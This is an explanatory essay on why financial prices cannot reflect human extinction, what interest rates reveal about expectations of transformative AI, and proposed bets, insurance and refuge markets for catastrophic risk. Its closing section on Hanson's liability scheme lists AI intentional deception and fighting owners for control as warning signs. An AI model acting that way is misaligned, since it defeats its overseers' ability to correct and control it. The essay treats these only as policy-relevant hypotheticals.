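# Why financial markets cannot price extinction and what interest rates reveal about AI expectations

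## How prices and interest rates carry beliefs about the future

The price of a financial asset depends on what its buyers expect to happen before it pays. A thirty-year government bond sold today pays out in the 2050s, so anyone who trades it has to take some view, however vague, of what the world will be like then. Economists have long used such prices to infer what investors believe about inflation, growth and central banks. In recent years some have tried the same with advanced artificial intelligence, which some AI researchers think could speed up economic growth enormously or kill everyone.

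Two claims dominate the discussion. The first is that financial markets cannot price human extinction, because no asset pays anyone in a world without survivors. The second is that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction soon, they would save less and long-term interest rates would be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, made the second claim in a January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*, and pointed out that long-term rates were low.

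An interest rate is another way of stating a price, so the claim that no price can reflect a world where everyone is dead seems to conflict with the claim that interest rates could show that investors fear such a world. Reconciling the two takes some bond arithmetic and one equation from asset pricing theory. It also helps to specify what kind of AI is at issue.

### What counts as transformative AI

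"Transformative AI" is AI that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is too vague to compare with a bond yield. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore split it into two precise cases: aligned transformative AI, which causes world GDP to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

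The 30% figure comes from the AI forecaster Tom Davidson, who used it in 2021 to define "explosive growth". It is roughly ten times the usual rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three and is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade.

The labels are a bit odd, because people who work on AI safety usually call a system aligned when its goals match human values, whereas here the word describes an outcome. The two cases also leave out much that falls between them, such as AI that lifts growth to 6% or AI that leaves people alive but powerless. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, whether through consumption or through existential risk. But the extreme definition is useful because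 growth of 30% should be easy to see in interest rates. Halperin conceded in a Macro Musings podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to somebody else. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment on a single date. Suppose one pays $100 in ten years and costs $82.03 today. Money growing at 2% a year turns $82.03 into $100 over ten years, so the bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it to maturity, is 2%:

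price = 100 / (1 + yield)^10

Suppose people become less keen to save. Fewer of them want the bond at $82.03, and its price falls to $74.41. The payment in ten years is still $100, so a new buyer earns 3% a year. Price and yield always move in opposite directions, so when newspapers report that yields rose, bondholders lost money. Here they lost about 9%. On a thirty-year bond, the same rise in yield from 2% to 3% takes the price from $55.21 to $41.20, a loss of about 25%.

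Most bonds also pay interest, called a coupon, twice a year. An analyst can treat such a bond as a bundle of zero-coupon bonds, one for each payment, so the idea is the same but the arithmetic is more complicated. Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2008) did this for US government debt in *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, fitting a smooth curve through the prices of the bonds on the market to get a yield for every maturity.

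### Taking out inflation

A hundred dollars may buy much less in ten years than it does now. The yield on an ordinary bond is a nominal rate, which combines the real interest rate (the return after inflation) with the inflation that lenders expect. Claims about saving and growth concern the real rate, because people who save care about what their money will buy later.

One can estimate expected inflation and subtract it from the nominal rate, but the estimates are poor, and Chow and colleagues thought this made most of the older research on real rates uninformative. The alternative is to use bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, which the US Treasury has sold since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. If consumer prices rise by 30% over the life of the bond, a principal of $100 becomes $130, and the coupons rise in proportion. A TIPS yield of 2% is therefore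 a real yield of 2%, whatever inflation turns out to be. If an ordinary bond of the same maturity yields 4.5%, the gap of 2.5 points is "breakeven inflation", the inflation rate at which the two bonds return the same. Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years.

TIPS yields measure the real rate directly but imperfectly. The price index used to adjust the payments lags by about two and a half months, which makes yields on short-dated TIPS erratic but hardly affects long-dated ones. Illiquidity has been a bigger problem than this lag or the theoretical risk of government default. Few investors were familiar with the bonds at first, some institutions had rules against holding them, and in May 2001 an industry committee recommended that the Treasury end the program. Buyers want a higher yield on a bond they may struggle to resell,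 and that extra yield has nothing to do with growth or extinction. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2018), in *Tips from TIPS*, found that TIPS yields exceeded true real yields by as much as 1 percentage point in the program's early days and by up to 3 points in the crisis of 2007–2008, mostly because of illiquidity.

Estimates differ on how much of the problem remains. In the Federal Reserve's *Tips from TIPS* (2019), an update of the same work, the liquidity premium stays around zero after the crisis, while Pflueger and Viceira (2015) still put it at 40 basis points in 2014. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point in TIPS yields could therefore reflect only a change in how easily the bonds trade. A rise of ten percentage points would be much harder to explain that way, since even the crisis estimate goes no higher than three.

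Someone who lends for ten years takes the risk that rates rise and the bond loses value, and may want extra yield, called a term premium, as compensation. A ten-year yield therefore combines the short-term rates that investors expect over the decade with a premium that changes over time. Statistical models can separate the two, but only imprecisely. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, ran four such models on US data. In all four, expected long-run real rates have risen by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021, but the estimates of their level differ by roughly a percentage point across the models.

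### Maturities and forward rates

Because bonds come in many maturities, their yields also contain information about timing. A ten-year yield is roughly an average of the rates for each of the ten years. If the five-year yield is 1% and the ten-year yield is 2%, the rate for the second five years must be about 3%. That 3% is a forward rate, the rate investors can lock in today for a loan that starts later. Traders call this one the "five-year, five-year-forward" rate.

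The forward rate taken from TIPS approximates the natural rate of interest, or r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Five years is long enough for the effects of most recessions and bursts of inflation to fade. Christensen and Rudebusch regard the forward rate as only a first approximation, because term and liquidity premiums distort forward rates just as they distort yields.

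Forward rates indicate when investors expect AI to bring change. Someone who expects an upheaval in 2050 and calm until then has no reason to demand a different return on a five-year loan. That belief should affect forward rates for around 2050, and have a smaller effect on yields that also average over the calm years. If forward rates for the last ten years of a thirty-year bond rose by three percentage points, its yield would rise by about one. The host of Macro Musings tested this logic by asking Halperin whether the eventual heat death of the universe should make interest rates very high. Halperin answered that it should, but only on loans that run that long.

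### The stochastic discount factor

To explain a price like the ten-year bond's $82.03, Cochrane's *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on asset pricing, starts from one investor's decision. Buying a little more of an asset means consuming a little less today, which reduces satisfaction now, but the payoff allows more consumption later, which adds satisfaction then. The investor keeps buying until the satisfaction lost on the last unit equals the satisfaction expected from its payoff. The theory predicts the price at which the two are equal.

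An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor than when they are rich. A payoff that arrives in a slump is therefore worth more than an equal payoff that arrives in a boom. The stochastic discount factor, M, expresses this as a number: the weight that investors put today on one unit of consumption in each possible future. "Stochastic" only means that M differs from one future to another and nobody knows in advance which will come about. Formally,

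M = β × u′(future consumption) / u′(consumption today)

where u′ is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption and β, a number slightly below one, stands for impatience. In the simplest common version u′ is one divided by consumption, so people who will consume twice as much as today give a future unit about half the weight. The price of any asset is then

price = E[M × payoff]

where E is the average over all possible futures, each counted according to its probability.

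If next year is equally likely to bring a boom with M at 0.8 or a slump with M at 1.1, the average of M is 0.95. A safe bond pays 1 in either case, so its price equals that average, and its yield is 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3%. Likewise, the ten-year bond at $82.03 per $100 corresponds to an average ten-year M of 0.82, provided its payment is safe in real terms. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because, when the payoff is safe, a change in the price has to come from a change in the average of M.

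A share's price is harder to interpret than a bond's. Suppose a share pays 1.5 in the boom and 0.5 in the slump. Its average payoff is also 1, but the formula gives a price of 0.875, well below the bond's 0.95, because the share pays most in the boom, when investors need the money least. A share price therefore depends on M, on expected profits, and on when those profits arrive. If the price jumps, investors may expect more profit, or they may have changed how they weigh the future.

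In an appendix to the 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it futile to extract beliefs about AI from share prices. They argued partly that AI could raise both profits and interest rates, which move share prices in opposite directions. If a company is worth its yearly profit divided by the interest rate, one that earns $5 a year forever is worth $100 at a rate of 5%. If AI doubles the profit and triples the rate, the value drops to about $67. They added that the winning company might not be listed on any exchange, and that a government might seize the gains. One reader objected in the comments that chipmakers' shares, measured against the rest of the market, could still be informative. That is a reasonable point about AI profits, but it doesn't help with extinction, which would leave every share worthless.

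Andrews and Farboodi set M to zero in futures where humans are extinct, on the presumption that investors today put no value on payouts after extinction. Textbooks normally forbid a zero because an asset that paid only in such a future would cost nothing, and the theory exists to rule out free payoffs. The exception makes sense for extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also allow a zero at the other extreme, in an economy so rich that nobody wants for anything. In a survivable disaster, M is high because the survivors are poor. Where M is zero, it cancels any payoff it multiplies, however large, but the zero is still included in the average of M, which is the price of a safe bond.

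### The efficient market hypothesis

A bond yield can at best show what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. Inferring the likely future from their beliefs requires the efficient market hypothesis, which claims that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably profit by trading on it. The reasoning is that traders seek profit. A trader who learns that a bond is overpriced sells it, others who find out do the same, and the selling lowers the price until there is no more money to make.

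Chow and colleagues treated the hypothesis as a sensible starting point. They argued that because real rates were low in early 2023, either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or the market had made an enormous mistake and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. The theory of M can be entirely right even if the hypothesis fails, in which case yields would accurately reflect what investors believe but would be a bad forecast. The hypothesis also assumes that traders who turn out to be right will survive to collect their profits.

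## Why asset prices ignore worlds without survivors

A trader who foresees a bankruptcy can sell the company's shares, wait for the news and collect. A trader who foresees human extinction cannot collect, and neither can anyone else. The argument that markets cannot price extinction builds on this in four steps:

1. A payout has value today only if somebody will be alive to use it.
2. Extinction leaves nobody alive, and it removes all owners at once.
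3. So M, the weight investors put today on a unit of consumption in a given future, is zero in every future where humans are extinct.
4. So the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures with survivors.

Step 1 doesn't require the investor to survive. People buy life insurance, which pays only after they die, because a spouse or children will outlive them. Step 2 separates extinction from an individual death, because in extinction the heirs die too, along with the insurer and the court that would have enforced the policy.

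### The survival probability cancels

Andrews and Farboodi put the last step into an equation. Take two assets that each make one payment on the same date, Y for one and Y′ for the other. The price of each is the average of M times its payment, so

price of Y / price of Y′ = E[M × Y] / E[M × Y′] = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last expression averages only over futures where M is above zero. Futures with M at zero add nothing to either average, so each price equals the probability that M is above zero multiplied by an average over only the futures where it is. That probability cancels because it is on both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

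In the earlier example of a boom and a slump, the safe bond cost 0.95 and the share cost 0.875. Adding a 10% chance of extinction lowers the bond to 0.855 and the share to 0.7875, provided the boom and the slump remain equally likely if humanity survives. The share still costs 92% as much as the bond, so someone who compared only the two prices could not detect the risk.

The equation holds only when both payments fall on the same date. If extinction risk is 2% a year, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving until a payment due next year and a 55% chance of surviving until one due in thirty years. A change in the yearly risk therefore changes the prices of long bonds relative to short ones.

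This also depends on nothing else changing. News that AI is more dangerous than people thought would probably alter what investors expect if everyone lives, such as profits or inflation, and that can move the ratio. A change in the ratio is therefore evidence that something besides extinction risk has changed, though a steady ratio is not evidence that extinction risk has stayed the same. Andrews and Farboodi look for such changes in bond yields around AI model releases.

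Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, reached much the same conclusion without the algebra. In August 2017, tensions between the United States and North Korea were rising, but financial markets had hardly reacted. In Bloomberg's *It's Hard to Price an 'Extinction Event' Like a North Korea War* (2017), one strategist attributed this to the difficulty of pricing such an event. Tabarrok's essay, FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), explained the difficulty further. Someone who expects IBM's dividends to fall can sell IBM and buy something else, but someone who sells everything because they expect nuclear war has nothing useful to buy. The bond market probably won't exist, nobody will enforce the title to a piece of land, and gold coins and canned food might help only if their owner survives.

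The remaining option is to spend everything now. Tabarrok thought this was a poor choice because each extra bit of spending brings less pleasure, and because the spender is ruined if the war never comes. So he took little comfort from calm markets. The S&P 500 barely changed during the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, and another economist, Lars Christensen, had inferred that the danger in 1962 was smaller than most people thought. On Tabarrok's argument, the index could have barely changed even if the danger had been large.

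A reply on the economics website Econlib (2017) agreed, but framed the argument in terms of relative prices, because an event that destroys everything gives no obvious reason for one asset's price to change against another's. It added that a 0.1% chance of nuclear war, though dreadful, would probably move shares by less than 0.1%, which nobody would notice among ordinary daily swings. US shares had slipped by then, and East Asian shares had fallen further. The writer guessed that investors feared a political crisis that stopped just short of nuclear war but damaged relations between the United States, Japan and China. That would fit the theory, since people can trade on a new cold war if they expect to live through it.

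### What a cautious AI developer gains

Suppose an AI developer's shares will pay 100 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest and all other risks, a 10% chance of extinction makes the shares worth 90.

The developer could spend 10 on safety work that halves the danger to 5%. This would cut the payout to 90, making the shares worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so a manager whose bonus depends on the share price would turn the project down. Yet the project would raise the price of every other asset that promises 100 on the same date from 90 to 95, a gain of 5.6% for owners who paid nothing towards it.

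If the same safety work costs only 3, the payout is 97, the shares are worth 0.95 × 97 = 92.15, and the shareholders are better off. So caution about extinction can raise the share price, in this example as long as it costs less than about 5.3. But the price rises only because the company's own payout is more likely to reach somebody, and the calculation would be the same if the 10% danger were a fire in the company's only data center.

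Even the cheap version of the safety program leaves the developer worth less than its rivals. A competitor with the same products and no safety program would be worth 95, and the developer would be worth 92.15, or 3% less, because it spent 3% of the payout on safety. As in the price-ratio equation, the extra chance of survival raises both companies' values by the same proportion, so only the cost of the program makes their values differ.

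Most of the benefit goes to other people. If all other assets in the economy were initially worth 9,000, the expensive project would add 500 to their value and take 4.5 from the developer. An investor who owned a share of every asset would gain far more than they lost and ought to vote for the project, so broad share ownership could in principle solve part of the problem. But the value of that investor's portfolio reflects only payouts, so it leaves out the benefit to eight billion people of a chance of survival five percentage points higher.

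### Disasters that leave survivors

Fear of a catastrophe that people survive, by contrast, raises the price of a safe bond. In the simple version of M, a unit of consumption is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much. With no growth, no impatience and no risk, M is 1, so a bond that pays 1 in a year costs 1 and yields zero.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that everyone's consumption halves. M is 2 in that case, so the bond costs 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.02 and yields about −2%. People accept this small loss because the bond will pay when they may badly need the money. If the 2% chance is of extinction instead, M is 0 in that case, so the bond costs 0.98 and yields about +2%. Extinction is far worse than halved consumption, but the same probability of it raises the yield instead of lowering it.

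The symmetry comes from that version of M. If people disliked poverty more, M after a halving might be 8. The bond would then cost 1.14 and yield about −12%. The yield in the extinction case would stay at +2%, because the zero for extinction doesn't depend on people's tastes.

Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, modeled both disasters that shrink the economy, such as the Great Depression, and disasters that end the world, such as all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision. At the model's baseline settings, each extra percentage point of yearly risk that output halves lowers the safe interest rate by about seven points. Each extra point of yearly risk that the world ends raises both the safe rate and the return on shares by one point, so the gap between them doesn't change. Andrews and Farboodi's equation, from two decades later, implies something close to this.

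The published version, *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006), dealt mainly with disasters that people survive. Barro counted 60 occasions in the twentieth century when one of 35 countries lost at least 15% of its GDP per person, a rate of 1.7% per country per year. Adding disasters of that frequency to the model cut the expected real return on short-term government debt from 12.7% to 3.5%. The actual return in rich countries since 1954 is below 2%, so survivable disasters may explain much of why safe rates are low.

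Nuclear war falls between the two kinds. The economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had objected in 1988 that the risk must have been higher before the Cuban missile crisis than after, and that real interest rates had not moved as disaster theory predicted. Barro replied that a nuclear scare increases both the probability that survivors will be very poor, which lowers the safe rate, and the probability that the government will never repay its debts, which raises it. In the model, a general default affects bond prices just as extinction does, because bondholders collect nothing in either case.

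The reply is fair, but if a nuclear scare can move rates either way, nuclear scares are a poor test of the theory. The same difficulty arises with AI. If investors in the bond example assign a 2% chance to halved consumption and a separate 2% chance to extinction, the bond's price is 0.96 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1 and its yield is zero, the same as if they saw no risk of either.

### Catastrophe odds drawn from market data

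In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (2013), Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang tried to infer from market data what disasters investors must have in mind. In their model, sudden shocks destroy part of the economy's capital. For the model to reproduce US share returns, interest rates and investment between 1947 and 2008, the shocks must occur about every 1.4 years and destroy 4% of capital on average. The yearly chance of losing 15% or more is then 1.7%. Barro got the same figure by counting disasters, although he measured losses of output rather than capital.

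The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated their formula much further in the Overcoming Bias post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*. Over two centuries, the formula gives a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that a shock destroys more than half of all capital, and a one in a hundred trillion chance that it destroys 80% or more. Hanson then used a more pessimistic estimate, based on actual economic contractions, and still got a chance of only about one in a million for a 95% loss.

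Hanson accepted that speculators wouldn't price extinction itself, "since all assets and investors are destroyed in those events". But he asked how likely extinction could be if a 95% loss was so improbable. His argument depends on near-extinctions being much more common than extinctions. That is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, which come in all sizes, but much less so for an engineered virus or a hostile AI, which might kill everyone without destroying any buildings.

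The formula has a problem of its own here. It gives the chance of a loss greater than L over T years as

1 − exp[−λT(1 − L)^α]

where λ is the frequency of shocks and α governs how quickly large ones become rare. For total loss, L is 1, the bracket (1 − L) is zero, and the whole expression is zero whatever the data. Nobody can use it to learn that total loss is unlikely, because the formula rules out total loss from the start.

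Hanson later added that the method would miss very big disasters if they follow a different pattern from small ones. He also argued that anyone who thinks speculators are too relaxed should expect to profit from options that pay out in huge disasters, and asked, "So why aren't you buying?" That is a good question about a crash that halves the stock market, but not about extinction, because no one would be left to collect (step 1). One reader suggested that traders price extreme risks as if they could sell before disaster strikes, and called this overconfidence. Any one trader might manage it, but every sale needs a buyer, so they can't all get out.

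### Staying bullish with a 10% chance of apocalypse

Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the investment firm BCA Research gave its clients advice based on the no-payout argument. In *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, its chief global strategist, Peter Berezin, put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war within twelve months at 10%, with "a huge margin of error" (quoted in The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed*). He still told clients to stay bullish on shares over the same period.

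Berezin argued that a nuclear war would make every asset worthless, so no choice of portfolio would help, and an investor should invest as if the war won't happen. From a purely financial point of view, he concluded, "you should largely ignore existential risk". Some outlets took him to mean that a nuclear war would be good for shares, which he denied in an interview for eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022).

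Willem Buiter (2022), a former chief economist of Citigroup, accepted in his reply that nobody can hedge against the apocalypse but rejected the conclusion. A share is worth the dividends investors expect from it, discounted for time and risk. A real chance that those dividends never arrive makes the share worth less today, and the same is true of the safest government bond. Buiter suspected that investors were underestimating both the probability of nuclear war and the damage it would do, and called the result an "apocalypse-denial bubble". In the full text, also published by Daily Maverick, he pointed out that the bubble could burst without a war, in which case people who had bet against shares would have been right to do so.

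Berezin is right about how to choose between assets that pay at the same time, and Buiter is right about the level of prices. They disagree about how much of the danger share prices already reflected. If investors had fully allowed for a 10% chance of annihilation, shares would rise by about 11% once the danger passed, and Berezin's clients would do well. If investors had ignored the danger, there would be no such rise. Buiter's bet pays only if other investors become frightened while everyone is still alive, because a trader can profit when opinions about extinction change but not if extinction happens.

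### What people would pay to survive

Asset prices are a poor guide to how much people want to avoid extinction, because most of what people would lose is not an asset. Economists can also measure this by looking at what people pay, or what wages they give up, to avoid small risks of death. US agencies use such estimates to value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones (2025) applied that figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% of $10 million), more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

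If the developer's shares are worth $90 billion when extinction risk is 10%, cutting the risk to 9% adds $1 billion to their value, before costs. By Jones's arithmetic, the same cut is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States. Nobody could pay that much at once, but the comparison gives an idea of how little of the benefit reaches the share price.

Jones then asked how much a society should spend to reduce extinction risk. In his baseline case, the risk over a decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across many simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases, even with no weight on future generations.

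These figures depend heavily on how much safety a dollar buys, which Jones had to assume. When the risk is low and spending barely reduces it, optimal spending in the model is zero. Neither the $100,000 nor the comparison with Covid-19 depends on that assumption. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In a lecture at the University of Tasmania, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh examined why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. He described survival as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. Each country therefore has reason to hope that others will bear the cost. Companies profit from more capable AI, while their safeguards also benefit rivals. Most of the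 people with the most at stake are not yet born, so they can't vote, bargain or buy insurance.

Leigh's argument is separate from the no-payout argument, although both imply too little caution. If an asset could pay its owner after extinction, traders could bet on the danger, and the price would show how worried they were. But the developer would still bear the whole cost of its safety work and receive only a small share of the benefit. Better information about the risk would not by itself give anyone a reason to pay to reduce it.

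### When all prices fall together

The claim that markets cannot price extinction is therefore correct only for some prices. The risk of extinction cancels out when one compares two assets that pay on the same date, but not when one compares an asset with money spent today, because people are certain to be alive today. In the example with the boom and the slump, the bond and the share each lost 10% of their price, so their prices relative to each other did not change.

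Extinction risk lowers the price of a payment more the later it is due. A 2% yearly risk takes 2% off the price of a payment due in one year and 45% off one due in thirty years, which adds about two percentage points to yields at every maturity. Share prices fall too, since most of their value lies in profits many years away. In Barro's 2005 model, a permanent 1% yearly risk of the end of the world lowers share prices by about a fifth, from 24.7 to 19.6 times current earnings.

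Tabarrok dismissed the idea of spending everything before the apocalypse, and few people would do it over a 2% risk. But prices can still fall if many people save a little less.

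## Bets and contracts meant to put a price on extinction

Bond and share prices respond to many things besides the risk of extinction, so several people have tried to design a bet or contract that responds to that risk alone. Any such design must pay the people who were right about the danger while they can still spend the money.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If yes shares on a candidate winning an election cost 30 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to profit by buying them, and the buying pushes the price up. The price therefore tends to end up near traders' average estimate of the probability.

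Prediction markets don't work for human extinction. A yes share would pay only when nobody could collect, so it is worthless to a trader whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. A no share pays $1 on a fixed date if anyone is alive, so it is in effect a zero-coupon bond. Everyone would like to buy no at a discount, but somebody would have to buy yes. *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is probably why the big real-money sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, have no market on human extinction.

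Manifold, a site where people trade a play currency called mana, has a market on human extinction. It resolves to no if a single biological human is alive on January 1, 2030. Yes shares ought to trade near zero, yet one trader defended a price of 14% in a comment, apparently about seven years before that date. Part of the gap may come from the return traders give up while they wait. For a trader who can earn 2% a year elsewhere, a certain dollar in seven years is worth 87 cents today. Yes and no prices add up to a dollar, so that trader has no reason to push yes below 13 cents.

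The pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, also pointed out that traders holding "no" shares can get better returns elsewhere, and compared these markets to opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". Traders on the 2030 question did find one scenario in which "yes" holders could collect their mana, where everyone has uploaded their minds to computers and no biological humans remain.

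Bets on smaller disasters can pay out, but their prices still leave out the worst cases. Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The market covers only cases in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle bets.

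Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 2% chance that it kills more than 5% of people but leaves survivors. The event in the question then has a 12% chance, but traders who care only about what they can collect will pay 2/90 of a dollar, or about 2 cents. The LessWrong post derives the general rule that a bet's break-even price is the probability of the event given that humanity survives until the bet settles. Over short periods, this price is close to the event's probability. The post gives the example of a bet on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would slow AI down. A 3% risk of extinction within the year raises the bet's value from 9 cents to 9.27.

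One way around the problem is to pay people before anyone knows the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a market in which forecasters give their probabilities one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. The final few forecasters get a flat fee, and each of the others gets

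r × ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

where q is the person's own forecast, q′ is the one before it and r is the last one. If the market multiplies this by $1,000, someone who raises the estimate from 5% to 10% earns about $36 if the last forecast is 12%, and loses about $17 if it is 5%.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that each forecaster does best by reporting honestly if the others do too. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and holds separate evidence. Neither assumption fits the dispute over AI well, because people start with very different beliefs and read many of the same arguments. The payments also depend only on what other forecasters think, so forecasters would lose no money for a mistake they all shared. *Bets on an Extreme Future* describes a related idea, betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably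 know more. Both methods could produce useful forecasts, but neither lets anyone profit from being right about extinction itself.

### Insurance

An insurer that sold a policy against human extinction would collect premiums every year and never pay a claim. Competing insurers could cut the premium almost to zero, but a sensible customer still wouldn't buy the policy.

Some proposals would make AI developers insure against the harm they cause, in the hope that reckless developers would pay more. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 billion, and a separate 1% chance of causing extinction. Its insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, all of it for the accident, because nobody would be left to make a claim after extinction. If the developer eliminated the danger of extinction, its premium wouldn't fall.

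Governments can insure bigger losses than companies can, but they too must survive the disaster to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, takes American nuclear power as a model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. A similar arrangement for AI might encourage insurers to cover large accidents, and the government could demand better security in return.

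AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for risks too large for ordinary insurance. Investors in such a bond earn a higher yield but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The extra yield over an ordinary government bond due on the same date would be a valuable public price for the risk of AI disasters. It wouldn't include the risk of extinction, because extinction would make both bonds worthless.

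### Refuge tickets

Robin Hanson's *Refuge Markets* instead proposed tickets to a shelter, which people could trade now and which would stay valuable until very close to extinction. The shelter might be down a mine, with years of food and power, and house forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs. The amateurs' places would be for sale years in advance, each for a particular period.

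The price of a refuge ticket would depend on interest rates and people's wealth as well as on the danger. In a later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore paired each refuge with a "resort" that would be about as spartan but offer no protection, such as a cheap hotel on the same site. The number of resort tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket measures the danger.

Suppose a week at the resort costs $500, and people would pay $1 million for a place in the refuge if they would otherwise die. With a 0.1% chance of a disaster that week, a refuge ticket is worth about $500 + $1,000 = $1,500, or three resort tickets. If the chance doubles, it is worth five. But if the added risk comes from a disaster that would also kill everyone in the refuge, the ticket is still worth three. Hanson suggested building refuges of several strengths to distinguish mild disasters from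 severe ones, but some disasters would kill people in even the strongest refuge. One design he mentioned would keep 36 people alive for four years and cost $2 million. That might be enough for a pandemic, but a hostile AI could wait for the supplies to run out or dig its way in.

Hanson also wanted tickets that are valid only if a certain event happens first, such as a government starting a geoengineering program. If a refuge ticket trades for five resort tickets with the program and three without it, that could mean that the program is dangerous, or that the government would start it only if the climate had already become dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues give a similar example of a health measure that works but that politicians adopt only when many people are dying. A market would correctly predict more deaths with the measure than without it.

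A reader objected that in a real crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replied in a later post that ticket prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honor them. The problem affects comparisons between policies only if a policy changes that chance. This is a fair defense of refuge tickets as a measure of survivable disasters. The tickets would also need a subsidy, since Hanson didn't expect sales to cover the cost of the shelters.

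### Near misses

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thought that Hanson's tickets might solve the problem of collecting a payout. But in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* ("futarchy" is Hanson's scheme for choosing policies with betting markets), he objected that a rational person who bets on a catastrophe makes money only if it happens. People who overestimate the danger gradually lose money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until disaster strikes, and perhaps not even then.

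If the true risk is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens for twenty years. In that case, a trader who judged the risk correctly and bet on disaster every year would lose every bet, while one who thought the risk was zero would win every time. In ordinary markets, traders who are wrong lose money and so have less influence on prices, but here the accurate trader would probably go broke first.

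Armstrong preferred markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. People survive these events, which happen often enough for both optimists and pessimists to lose money when they are wrong.

In March 2026, Polymarket ran a market for a few hours on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon. The price implied a 22% chance of a detonation during 2026, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026). Traders had exchanged at least $650,000 before Polymarket took the page down, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* put the figure close to $1 million. Critics had complained that people with military secrets could profit.

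Even if 22% was a good estimate, finding the probability of extinction requires multiplying it by the chance that a detonation would kill everyone, which no near-miss market can estimate. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of extinction is 0.022%, and if it is one in ten, the probability is 2.2%.

Hanson's *Foom Liability* uses near misses to change what AI companies do. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it. A company whose AI caused harm would owe damages of

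D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra sum and F is a number above one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, intentional deception and fighting the owners for control. With M at $10 million, H at $40 million and F at 2, an accident with none of the signs would cost the company $50 million, while one with five of them would cost $1.6 billion. Companies would have to carry insurance for these sums, so insurers would have to estimate the risk of a near miss and charge for it in advance.

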